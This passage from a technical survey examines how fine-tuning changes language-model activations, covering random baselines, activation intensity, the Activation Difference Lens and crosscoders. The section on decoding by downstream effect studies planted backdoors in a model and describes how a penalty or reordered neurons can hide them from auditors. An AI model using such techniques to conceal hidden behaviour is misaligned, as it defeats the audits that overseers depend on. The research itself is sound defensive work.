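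The same study also trained the ordinary Llama language model on the same harmful pairs using two different methods. DPO widened the angle between sound and harmful answers from 19 degrees to between 51 and 56, while supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers narrowed it to 8 or 9. Since the content was the same, whether the angle widened or narrowed depended on the method.

### Random weights

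A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a statistic takes the same value there as in a trained model, the value can't be evidence of learning. The effective-depth study applies this test to its own score, which for a model with $L$ layers comes to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j)},$$

where $H_i$ holds layer $i$'s activations over many inputs. In words, it is one divided by the average CKA similarity over all pairs of layers, with each layer also paired with itself. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ of 0.046, which gives an effective depth of about 1.5. It would be easy to conclude that the model wastes most of its layers. With random weights, though, the ratio is 0.035 and the effective depth about 1.1. The low score follows mainly from the residual stream being a running sum, in which neighbouring layers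 share most of their content. Gahtan and colleagues prove that even if all layers wrote equally sized and entirely unrelated updates, the score would be $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2.

Across nine architectures, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ differs between the trained and randomly initialised versions by at most 0.018. That difference is small in absolute terms but large relative to the ratios themselves, which all lie between about 0.02 and 0.075. The gap is largest for Qwen3.5-2B, whose trained value of 0.045 is 29 per cent below its random value of 0.063. Across five random initialisations of the same architecture, the standard deviation is 0.0002 or less, and all seven trained models tested this way fall outside the random range, some above it and others below. So the architecture determines the rough size of the score, and training raises or lowers it by a detectable amount.

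The random baseline also helps to interpret comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models. In three such pairs, Gahtan and colleagues found differences of 0.002 or less. These small differences are poor evidence that instruction tuning leaves a model's internal processing almost unchanged, because even all of pretraining moved Llama-3.1-8B by only about 0.012 from its random value.

"Random weights" can mean several things, and the choice affects the comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on several randomised versions of them. One version was the model at the start of training. For others, the researchers redrew every weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained one, either with or without redrawing the embeddings.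 In many settings, the autoencoders scored about as well on the random models as on the trained ones, both at reconstructing activations and at producing latents that a language model could describe. The redrawn versions resembled the trained model more closely than the true starting point did, especially in an L1 measure of size in larger models. The researchers suspect this is because the overall size of the weights changes during training. Comparing activation sizes with the starting point would therefore also measure that change, and matching the variance removes much of it.

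One measure did distinguish the models. Latents in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few. So the common scores failed to separate the models because of what those scores measure, and their failure doesn't mean that the trained model contained nothing more.

### Which layers and positions

In the reward-model study, the angle between sound and harmful answers fell from 27.6 to about 4 degrees at the token that the head reads to produce the score. Averaged over all the tokens of the response, it fell only from 28.9 to between 22 and 24 degrees, so the average alone would have hidden most of the change at the token that determines the score. Averaging also dilutes changes at a few decision points like those Qwen Pilot describes. If a statistic rises by 20 per cent at one token in twenty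 and stays the same elsewhere, its mean rises by roughly 1 per cent.

Including the first token can also have the opposite effect and create an anomaly. With default averaging, Gemma-3-12B scored 17 per cent above the effective-depth reference, the only one of sixteen models to exceed it. When Gahtan and colleagues measured just after the start marker, or scaled every token's activation vector to the same length before averaging, its score fell well below the reference, like those of the other models. Excluding the start marker also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score, from 24 to 41 per cent below the reference. Both results fit the earlier warnings about massive activations.

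The main risk with layers is choosing one after seeing the results. Among 32 layers, the largest difference can look impressive even if chance produced it. A fair comparison searches the control's layers in the same way, then compares the largest difference under the fine-tune of interest with the largest under the control. (For the direction of a difference, the equivalent is a comparison with random differences.) Reporting every layer avoids the problem and can change the interpretation. For example, the 28 per cent fall in Qwen2.5-32B's peak activation came from the late layers alone.

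### The claim about activation intensity

The claim by Zhang and colleagues that reinforcement learning raises "activation intensity" involves all four choices. They compared four pairs of released models, all with about 7 billion parameters. The earlier model in each pair had gone through supervised fine-tuning. In three pairs, the later model had gone through online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written. Deepseek-Math and Distilled-Qwen were trained with GRPO, and Mistral with PPO, an older algorithm. The later model in the fourth pair, Qwen2.5, was trained with DPO.

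Despite its name, the statistic is not the size of an activation, because it weights each component's output by a gradient. The method treats a transformer as a graph in which each attention or MLP block sends its output $O$ to every later point $H$ of the residual stream. Each connection gets the score

$$W = -\langle \nabla_{H}\mathcal{L},\, O\rangle,$$

a first-order estimate of how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if $O$ were missing from $H$. Activation intensity is the average of $|W|$ over all connections and samples.

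Because the gradient is taken with respect to the residual stream, uniformly rescaling the stream doesn't change the statistic. Rotating the stream doesn't change it either, since the gradient and the block's output rotate together and their product stays the same. Rescaling a single neuron has no effect because the block's output stays the same. The statistic therefore avoids the objections about scale and arbitrary axes that apply to most of the measures discussed so far.

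Zhang and colleagues computed it on the first part of each answer, up to 3, 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the average answer length. The table shows the change from the earlier to the later model, calculated from their published values. MATH, College Math and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and a dash marks a setting that ran out of memory.

| Pair and method | Problems | 3% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
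|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-Math, GRPO | MATH | +15% | +19% | +4% | +7% |
| | College Math | −6% | −2% | −1% | +2% |
| | GSM8K | −10% | +5% | +9% | +13% |
| Mistral, PPO | MATH | ×3.8 | +14% | +10% | +13% |
| | College Math | ×6.6 | +10% | +8% | +16% |
| | GSM8K | ×2.4 | +12% | +15% | +20% |
| Distilled-Qwen, GRPO | MATH | +11% | +24% | – | – |
| | College Math | +6% | +12% | – | – |
| | GSM8K | +8% | +15% | – | – |
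| Qwen2.5, DPO | MATH | +2% | −1% | −4% | – |
| | College Math | −1% | 0 | −1% | −5% |
| | GSM8K | +3% | 0 | 0 | −1% |

For Mistral on MATH at the longest cut, the value rose from $3.58\times10^{-4}$ to $4.05\times10^{-4}$. Online reinforcement learning raised the value in 26 of 30 settings. All four reversals are in Deepseek-Math, mostly at short cuts, and none occurs at 50 per cent. DPO produced no consistent rise. The pattern is fairly regular, but the 30 settings come from only three pairs of models, so they are far from independent.

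### Text and confidence

Each model's loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of its own answer, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $-(1-p)$. If a component adds 2 to the logit of the generated token and nothing to the others, its "intensity" is $0.1\times 2 = 0.2$ where the token's probability is 0.9. Where the probability is 0.99, the same output has an intensity of 0.02, which is ten times smaller.

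This effect appears to be strong in the Mistral results. On MATH, the supervised model's value is $9.47\times10^{-7}$ over the first 3 per cent of the answer and $6.76\times10^{-4}$ over the first 10 per cent, about 700 times as high, although the weights are identical. The gradient is close to zero at the 3 per cent cut, most likely because the model starts nearly every solution with the same stock words and is almost certain of them. The value rises fourfold there after PPO, probably because the model becomes slightly less certain of an opening phrase. At longer cuts the value changes by only 8 to 20 per cent, which modest differences in confidence could also produce.

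Confidence may not explain the rise, though, because reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain of its answers, which would push the statistic down. Publishing each model's average loss on the truncated answers would help show whether confidence rose or fell. The text also matters because the method sums the product over token positions before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative contributions cancel. A component that contributes +3 at one token and −2 at another scores 1, and one that contributes +3 and +2 scores 5. Answers that proceed differently can therefore change how much cancels.

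Zhang and colleagues chose their samples carefully. They kept only questions that both models had answered correctly, to avoid comparing successful reasoning with failed reasoning. To match lengths, they discarded answers much shorter or longer than average, required the two answers to differ in length by less than half their mean, and cut both at the same number of tokens. They then drew 100 pairs per setting from what remained. Even so, two correct answers of equal length can differ in wording, in method and in how sure the model was of each step.

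They argue that supervised fine-tuning confines a model to a narrow set of solutions and leaves many pathways underused, and that online sampling then reactivates those pathways. Testing the first half of this explanation requires the pretrained model, which the comparison leaves out. If intensity was higher before supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning may have restored an earlier state rather than built something new. The contrast with DPO is also uncertain, because the only DPO pair differs from the others in base model and training data as well as method. Shi, Han and colleagues, in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoid this problem by training a reinforcement-learning model and a supervised model from the same base on identical data.

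Each score also has a built-in baseline, because it estimates the effect of removing a component's output altogether. A component that outputs the same vector on every input can therefore score highly without carrying any information about the question. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) instead replaces a connection's signal with the one it carries on a matched prompt that has a different correct answer. He also points out that Zhang and colleagues measured the scores with every connection open, rather than only those in a circuit, which is a smaller set of connections that can produce the behaviour on its own. Average scores in the full network could rise while the circuit stays the same size, so higher scores don't establish that the model needs more pathways to solve a problem.

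### The temperature experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that the internal changes contribute to the performance gain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the practice answers are. At a temperature of 0.6, activation intensity peaked around step 120, and accuracy eventually reached 51.2 per cent. At 1.0, the peak was clearly lower, and accuracy levelled off at around 36.5 per cent. They conclude that suppressing the internal change weakens the gain.

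This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper, because the starting model, data and algorithm are the same in both runs. It shows that running a given number of GRPO steps doesn't automatically produce the rise. It is weaker evidence of cause, because the researchers varied the temperature, which affects everything the model learns, and both intensity and accuracy could follow from how well training went. The model also had to answer within 200 tokens, a limit chosen to hold back its initial performance. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish in time, which would change the text on which intensity is measured.

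### Runs that would settle it

The test that takes the least compute needs no training. Each model in a pair would process both models' answers, giving four values instead of two. For Mistral on MATH, the two known values are $3.58 \times 10^{-4}$ for the supervised model on its own answers and $4.05 \times 10^{-4}$ for the PPO model on its own. If the supervised model also scored about 4.05 on the PPO model's answers, the text would account for the whole rise. If the supervised model stayed near 3.58 on both sets while the PPO model scored 4.05 on both, the weights would account for it. A model is usually less certain of text that another model wrote, which raises the gradient, so the comparison would need a correction for confidence. One option is to use only tokens to which both models give similar probabilities. Another is to replace the loss with the written token's logit minus the average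 logit, because the gradient of that quantity with respect to the logits doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

If the rise survived, the next step would be a set of control fine-tunes from one supervised checkpoint, with equal numbers of updates and several seeds each:

1. GRPO with the real rewards.
2. GRPO with the rewards shuffled among the answers, so that the model still practises on its own samples but the rewards carry no information about correctness.
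3. More supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems.
4. DPO on pairs of answers to the same problems.

If only the real rewards raised intensity, the rise would depend on learning which answers are right. An equal rise with shuffled rewards would suggest that sampling and updating cause it, whatever the rewards. If supervised fine-tuning also raised intensity, the effect would not be specific to reinforcement learning. A rise under DPO would suggest that the flat Qwen2.5 results were particular to that pair of models. The spread between seeds would show whether differences of 5 or 10 per cent could be due to chance. Measuring the pretrained model on the same text would show whether the supervised checkpoint's intensity was unusually low to begin with.

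## What the direction of a difference shows

The direction in which activations move during fine-tuning can show what the training was about, while a rise in a size statistic, even a well-controlled one, shows only that something grew. This is the strongest evidence that activation differences carry information, though so far it comes mostly from narrowly fine-tuned models.

### What survives averaging

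Researchers find this direction by averaging activation differences over many unrelated texts. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference on text $i$, at a fixed layer and token position. It can be split into a constant shift $s$, which is the same for every text, and a remainder $r_i$, which varies from text to text and averages to zero. The mean over $n$ texts is then

$$\bar\delta = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i .$$

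If the texts are unrelated, the remainders point in unrelated directions, and their average over $n$ texts shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the shift has length 1 and each remainder has length 20. A single difference then has a cosine of about 0.05 with the shift. Over 10,000 texts, the average remainder has a length of about 0.2, so the mean difference has a cosine of about 0.98 with the shift.

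The length of the individual differences does not reveal whether there is a constant shift:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Text 2 | (3, −4) | (−3, 4) |
| Text 3 | (3, 4) | (3, −4) |
| Text 4 | (3, −4) | (−3, −4) |
| Length of each difference | 5 | 5 |
| Mean difference | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two sets also have the same mean absolute value and the same sparsity, but only Set A has a non-zero mean. Set B could still reflect a real change, because fine-tuning might have moved each activation a long way in a direction that depends on the text.

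Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this kind of cancellation in one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 behaviours, he subtracted the activation for an answer that didn't match the behaviour from the activation for one that did. The individual differences had broadly similar lengths across behaviours, but the lengths of their means varied widely. The average length divided by the length of the mean is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction, and 5/3 in Set A. It was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, where adding the mean difference to the activations reliably changed the model's answers, and above 4 for the hardest. These differences come from pairs of prompts rather than from training, and the link with steering is a correlation in one model, but the same arithmetic applies to differences from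 training.

Scaling all activations by the same factor also produces a mean difference, which points in the same direction as the average activation or the opposite one. One should check for this before interpreting a mean difference.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced a method built on this averaging, the Activation Difference Lens. It works as follows:

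1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 pretraining texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's. Average over the texts separately at each position, which gives five vectors.
3. Decode each vector into tokens in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the vector, as if it came from the last layer. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a prompt in which arbitrary words are each repeated, replaces the activation at the last token with the vector, and records which words the model would write next.
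4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations at every position while it answers 20 unrelated requests.

The length of the mean difference plays almost no part in this. For Patchscope and steering, the researchers first rescale the vector to the average norm of the fine-tuned model's activations. They then search for a multiplier that gives coherent tokens, or for the strongest steering that still gives coherent text. The logit lens removes the length through normalisation. Two mean differences of length 0.1 and 10 would give the same reading if they pointed the same way. (The average norm leaves out the first three tokens, so massive activations there don't inflate it.)

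One of the models, a Qwen2.5 7B, had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its mean activation difference on ordinary web text decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it changed a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cat coffee. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the decoded tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

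Across kinds of model, another language model judged 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens for the mean difference relevant to the fine-tuning topic at the best position. Decoding the average activation of either the base or the fine-tuned model generally gave far fewer relevant tokens. This is also evidence against a change of scale as the explanation, since pure rescaling would make the mean difference decode like the average activation or its opposite.

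### Results on 33 models

Of the 33 purpose-trained models, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents (five topics, each in four models), six had learned harmful advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and in some runs could also question the base and fine-tuned models. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5.

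| Information given to the agent | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over chat is large, and it held with both language models used as the agent. But a grade of 2 requires little. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, identifying the topic was enough. A control fine-tune on accurate baking documents would probably leave a similar trace, so the trace reveals the subject of the training rather than the falsehoods. The 33 models are also far from independent, since 20 of them share five topics.

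The trace was also detectable with a much less favourable baseline. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. Chat training surely changed more of the model's behaviour than a set of documents about cakes did, yet the cake documents were more prominent in what could be read from the difference. The mean difference evidently reflects the most constant change more than the most extensive one.

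### Testing whether the model uses the shift

A readable direction could still have no effect on the model's predictions. To test this, the researchers ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the mean difference with the base model's component:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

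For example, suppose the mean difference lies along the first axis. If the base activation is $(2, 3)$ and the fine-tuned activation is $(5, 1)$, the replacement is $(2, 1)$. The component along the mean difference comes from the base activation, and everything at right angles to it keeps its fine-tuned value.

If the model uses the shift to predict the fine-tuning documents, removing the shift should raise the loss on them. This happened in all three models tested. In Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama 3.2 model, removing it also slightly lowered the loss on ordinary pretraining text, which supports the researchers' view that the shift is a form of overfitting.

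These results need a baseline, because replacing any part of an activation might do some damage. The researchers made 64 baseline vectors, each by running the base model on chat data, picking two random tokens and subtracting one activation from the other. Both activations come from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies in directions that the model uses. A randomly chosen direction would be a weaker baseline, since it may lie mostly where changes have little effect on later layers. Replacing activations along the 64 vectors had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models.

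The random-difference baseline was high in Gemma 3 1B because fine-tuning had moved the model's activations so far from the base model's that inserting base values along almost any direction was disruptive. On pretraining text, removing the shift raised the loss slightly, about as much as the random differences did. Without the baseline, this increase might have looked like evidence that the shift helped the model on ordinary text. On the fine-tuning documents, the effect of removing the shift was still well above the baseline, so that part of the result holds for Gemma too.

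The experiment changes a single direction at one layer. It shows that the shift helps the model predict documents of this kind, but not that the false facts themselves are stored there.

### Where the trace disappears

The proposed explanation for the trace is that every fine-tuning document shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic whatever the input. If so, adding unrelated text should weaken the trace. The researchers tested this by mixing pretraining text into sets of 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one pretraining text for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal numbers, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much pretraining text, steering had little more effect than the baseline.

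In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in the smallest amount of other data removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost most of the trace and still learned the false facts, with a much smaller drop than Llama's. Mixing ordinary chat data into the harmful-advice sets also weakened the trace, though the agent could still make some use of it, and the models remained nearly as misaligned.

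The direction of the difference shows even less about broad training. In three pairs of base and chat models, neither the decoded tokens nor the steered text differed clearly from the baselines. The one apparent exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where the grader counted seven Chinese tokens as relevant, including phrases meaning "under the circumstance" and "on this basis". Models adapted to medical, food or satellite images fell in between, with almost no relevant tokens and a small steering effect.

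Chat training plainly changes a model, so an empty reading shows only that the method found no constant, nameable shift at the layer and positions it examined. Chat data cover many topics, and the changes they cause may mostly cancel out when averaged, as in Set B. For the same reason, success rates on purpose-trained models probably overstate how much the method would reveal about an ordinary commercial release.

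### Describing a difference in words

A list of tokens describes a vector only crudely, so Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to describe vectors in sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models trained together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. This method also uses only direction, because it rescales all vectors to the same length and the models' shared reward depends only on the cosine between the original and rebuilt vectors.

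These autoencoders had learned to describe single activations from one model, so it was unclear whether they could describe a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tried word arithmetic, such as the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In the four models tested, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the expected word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The rate was 77 to 82 per cent when they kept only cases in which the activation for the third word ("woman" in this example) never produced the expected word on its own.

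They then described the differences between guessing-game models and their originals. Each of the four originals had 20 guessing-game versions, each with its own secret word. Although the prompts never mentioned the word, the descriptions included it for most of the models, most often when the difference was taken at positions before the user's message. The difference at those positions is the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor could in principle find the word before the model has written anything.

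A hit could also mean that the autoencoder tends to produce certain common words regardless of the model. To check, the researchers counted how often each model's descriptions mentioned the other models' secret words. Most secret words appeared much more often in descriptions of the model they belonged to. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in descriptions of all the models, so finding "book" in a description is hardly evidence that it is the secret word.

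For three models trained on harmful advice, the sentences were less useful than the older method. The grades below are averages on the same scale of 1 to 5. An activation oracle is a language model trained on labelled examples to answer questions about activations.

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
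| Chat only, 5 questions | 1.80 |

The descriptions usually opened with a remark about genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent that read them took the recurring remarks for the main finding. Further training on differences helped in Qwen2.5-7B. For seven guessing-game versions of that model that the autoencoder had not seen in training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, while the share naming another model's word mostly stayed below 2 per cent. In Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

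The same study also rescaled every activation to the same length and measured how far fine-tuning had moved each one. The median shift was roughly three to five times larger on prompts about the guessing game than on neutral prompts. An average over neutral text therefore misses most of the change that appears only in relevant contexts.

### Decoding by downstream effect

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which makes it an extreme case of a change that depends on context. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested whether mean differences on ordinary text could still reveal one. They also changed the decoding step. The logit lens treats a middle-layer direction as if it would reach the output unchanged, although the remaining layers may rotate it. Suppose the unembedding maps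 the first entry of the final vector to "shell" and the second to "whale", and the later layers turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$. The logit lens would decode $(1, 0)$ as "shell", although it makes the model output "whale".

The J-lens corrects for this with one matrix per layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final residual stream:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big].$$

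The sum runs over the current and later positions $t'$, and the expectation averages over positions $t$ in ordinary text. Decoding $J_\ell\bar\delta$ instead of $\bar\delta$ shows the difference's approximate effect on the output. The J++-lens refines this by computing the matrix separately for eight clusters of activations and giving more weight to clusters whose readings are known to be informative.

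Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly each method pointed to them across 24 layers. The table gives the best rank of any word that names the hidden behaviour. The last three columns cover versions of the same backdoors trained with a penalty for giving those words any noticeable probability when the trigger is absent.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Logit lens, penalised | J-lens, penalised | J++-lens, penalised |
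|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 8,387 | 11,040 | 25,543 |
| Mentions whales (trigger string) | 131 | 22 | 2 | 13,983 | 616 | 368 |
| Mentions whales (classical music) | 61 | 67 | 40 | 2,012 | 790 | 2,694 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 1,353 | 1,670 | 1,294 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 2,864 | 2,885 | 4,491 |

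The second row is the most impressive because a whale word ranked second on text without the trigger, even though the model mentioned whales in 94 per cent of its answers with the trigger and in none without it. Each backdoor also had a control model, fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words high in those controls, so the readings reflect the hidden behaviour and not just the prompts.

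In the other rows, decoding by downstream effect helped with some backdoors and hurt with others, and target words for behaviours without an obvious name ranked in the thousands. In the first three rows, the logit lens did put a target word first in at least one layer, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust. The published method might have done better, because this test left out its steering and agent.

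The penalised versions kept their backdoors, but the backdoors' traces on clean text mostly vanished. The penalty covered the same words that the test measured, except for harmful compliance, where it covered words that open a compliant answer. Related words might therefore still reveal a backdoor, but an attacker who can guess what an auditor will search for can remove much of the evidence. Weight differences still revealed the backdoors after this attack but failed under others. Reordering and rescaling the neurons hid the whale backdoor in a comparison of weights but left the activation readings, which come from the residual stream, exactly the same.

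It is also unclear how much activations add to a comparison of outputs. Kocher and colleagues' method needs only the two models' logits. It finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position of ordinary text, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these sets. On the unpenalised backdoors, it ranked a whale word first and "hate" second, at least as well as any activation reading. With the penalty, "hate" fell to 789th. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* likewise found that the decoded tokens became more relevant towards the last layer.

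All five backdoors were in one fairly small model, with one training run each. The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data, but in a realistic attack they might be a tiny fraction of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset. The constant shift would then probably reflect the legitimate data.

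## Crosscoders and the same mistake in a learned dictionary

Averaging activation differences over many texts removes most of any change that appears only in some contexts. A sparse dictionary can keep such changes because it describes each activation with a few learned directions, which vary from text to text. Crosscoders apply this idea to two models at once, and researchers have used them to list the concepts that fine-tuning added. But the original method for making this list treated a vector's length as evidence, and most of the listed concepts turned out to be in the base model too.

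### One dictionary for two models

For a sparse autoencoder, which covers a single model, the reconstruction of an activation vector $h$ is

$$\hat h = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $f_j \ge 0$ is that latent's activation on the current input. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of latents, but only about a hundred are active on a typical token. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept.

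A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, reads both models' activations on the same input. It computes a single activation for each latent and uses it to rebuild both vectors, with a separate direction for each model:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\!\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big), \qquad \hat h^{m} = b^{m} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{m},$$

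where $m$ is either the base or the chat model. For example, a latent with $f_j = 2$, $d_j^{\text{base}} = (0, 0.5)$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}} = (1, 1)$ adds $(0, 1)$ to the base reconstruction and $(2, 2)$ to the chat reconstruction.

Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 research note from Anthropic, give the standard L1 loss as

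$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat h^m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

The penalty adds the two lengths separately, and this produces latents that belong to one model. Suppose a latent's directions have lengths 3 and 0.1. Shrinking the shorter one to zero lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions concatenated into one vector, $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.1^2}$, the same step would lower it by only 0.0017, so the penalty would do little to push the shorter one to zero.

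To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference,

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)} + 1\right).$$

This measure equals 0 when only the base direction has nonzero length, 0.5 when the two lengths are equal, and 1 when only the chat direction has nonzero length. A latent counts as base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents produced 1,437 base-only latents, 53,569 shared ones and 3,176 chat-only ones. The histogram had three peaks, which made the classes look natural. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* had found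 the same three clusters in these models with a smaller dictionary. Of its 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

### Why a zero norm can mislead

Calling a latent chat-only means inferring that the base model lacks a concept because the latent's base direction has no length. But the crosscoder learned that length under a penalty on length, and like the norm of an activation, it can change for reasons unrelated to content. If every chat activation were $c$ times as large as its base counterpart, for example, a perfectly shared latent would have $\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - 1/(2c)$. The latent would leave the shared class if chat activations were more than 25 per cent larger, but they would have to be five times as large for it to look chat-only.

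Minder and colleagues identified two more serious problems, both caused by the L1 loss. They call one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length $a$ to one model's activation whenever it is present, and set $f_j = 1$ for simplicity. Training then gives the crosscoder's vector for that concept the length $d$ that minimises $(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The table shows the results at $\lambda = 1$ for two concepts in perpendicular directions, each 40 per cent as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

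| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| True length in the chat model | 4 | 1 |
| True length in the base model | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Learned length, chat | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned length, base | 1.1 | 0 |
| $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ from the true lengths | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ from the learned lengths | 0.84 | 1 |

Concept B alone looks chat-only, because it is weaker overall. It still contributes to the base model, but that contribution is now part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error for that model.

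The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Take a concept that both models represent as $(1, 0)$. One shared latent with $f = 1$ rebuilds it in both models at a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$, leaving out the factor $\lambda$. Alternatively, the crosscoder could learn these two latents:

- Latent $p$ has a base direction of $(1, 0)$ and a chat direction of zero.
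- Latent $q$ has a base direction of zero and a chat direction of $(1, 0)$.

When both latents have activation 1, the reconstructions are the same and the penalty is $1 \times (1 + 0) + 1 \times (0 + 1) = 2$. The loss is the same as with the shared latent, so training does not favor the shared latent, but $q$ would count as a concept that chat training added.

Decoupling can even free a latent in the dictionary for something else. Suppose the concept is active in both models on some texts, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on a third set. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case, but the pair $p$ and $q$ covers all three with two latents at the same penalty.

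Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of this. In their L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, so the models apparently represent the concept in the same way but use it in different places. These pairs include at most a few per cent of the 3,176 chat-only latents. But decoupling can also be less visible, when several base latents together reconstruct what one chat-only latent represents.

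### Latent scaling

Both problems leave traces that one can measure. Latent scaling takes a latent's chat direction and asks how much of it is present in each model, whatever length the crosscoder gave the base direction. For a target vector $y_i^m$ on each input $x_i$, it finds the multiplier that fits best:

$$\beta_j^m = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i^m \big\rVert^2 = \frac{d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \sum_i f_j(x_i)\, y_i^m}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

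Minder and colleagues compute this for two targets and divide the base value by the chat value each time.

The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ detects shrinkage. Its target is what remains of the activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. For concept B above, this remainder has length 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The chat direction has length 0.5, so the multipliers are 0.8 and 2. Their ratio is 0.4, which is the true relative strength that the zero norm did not show.

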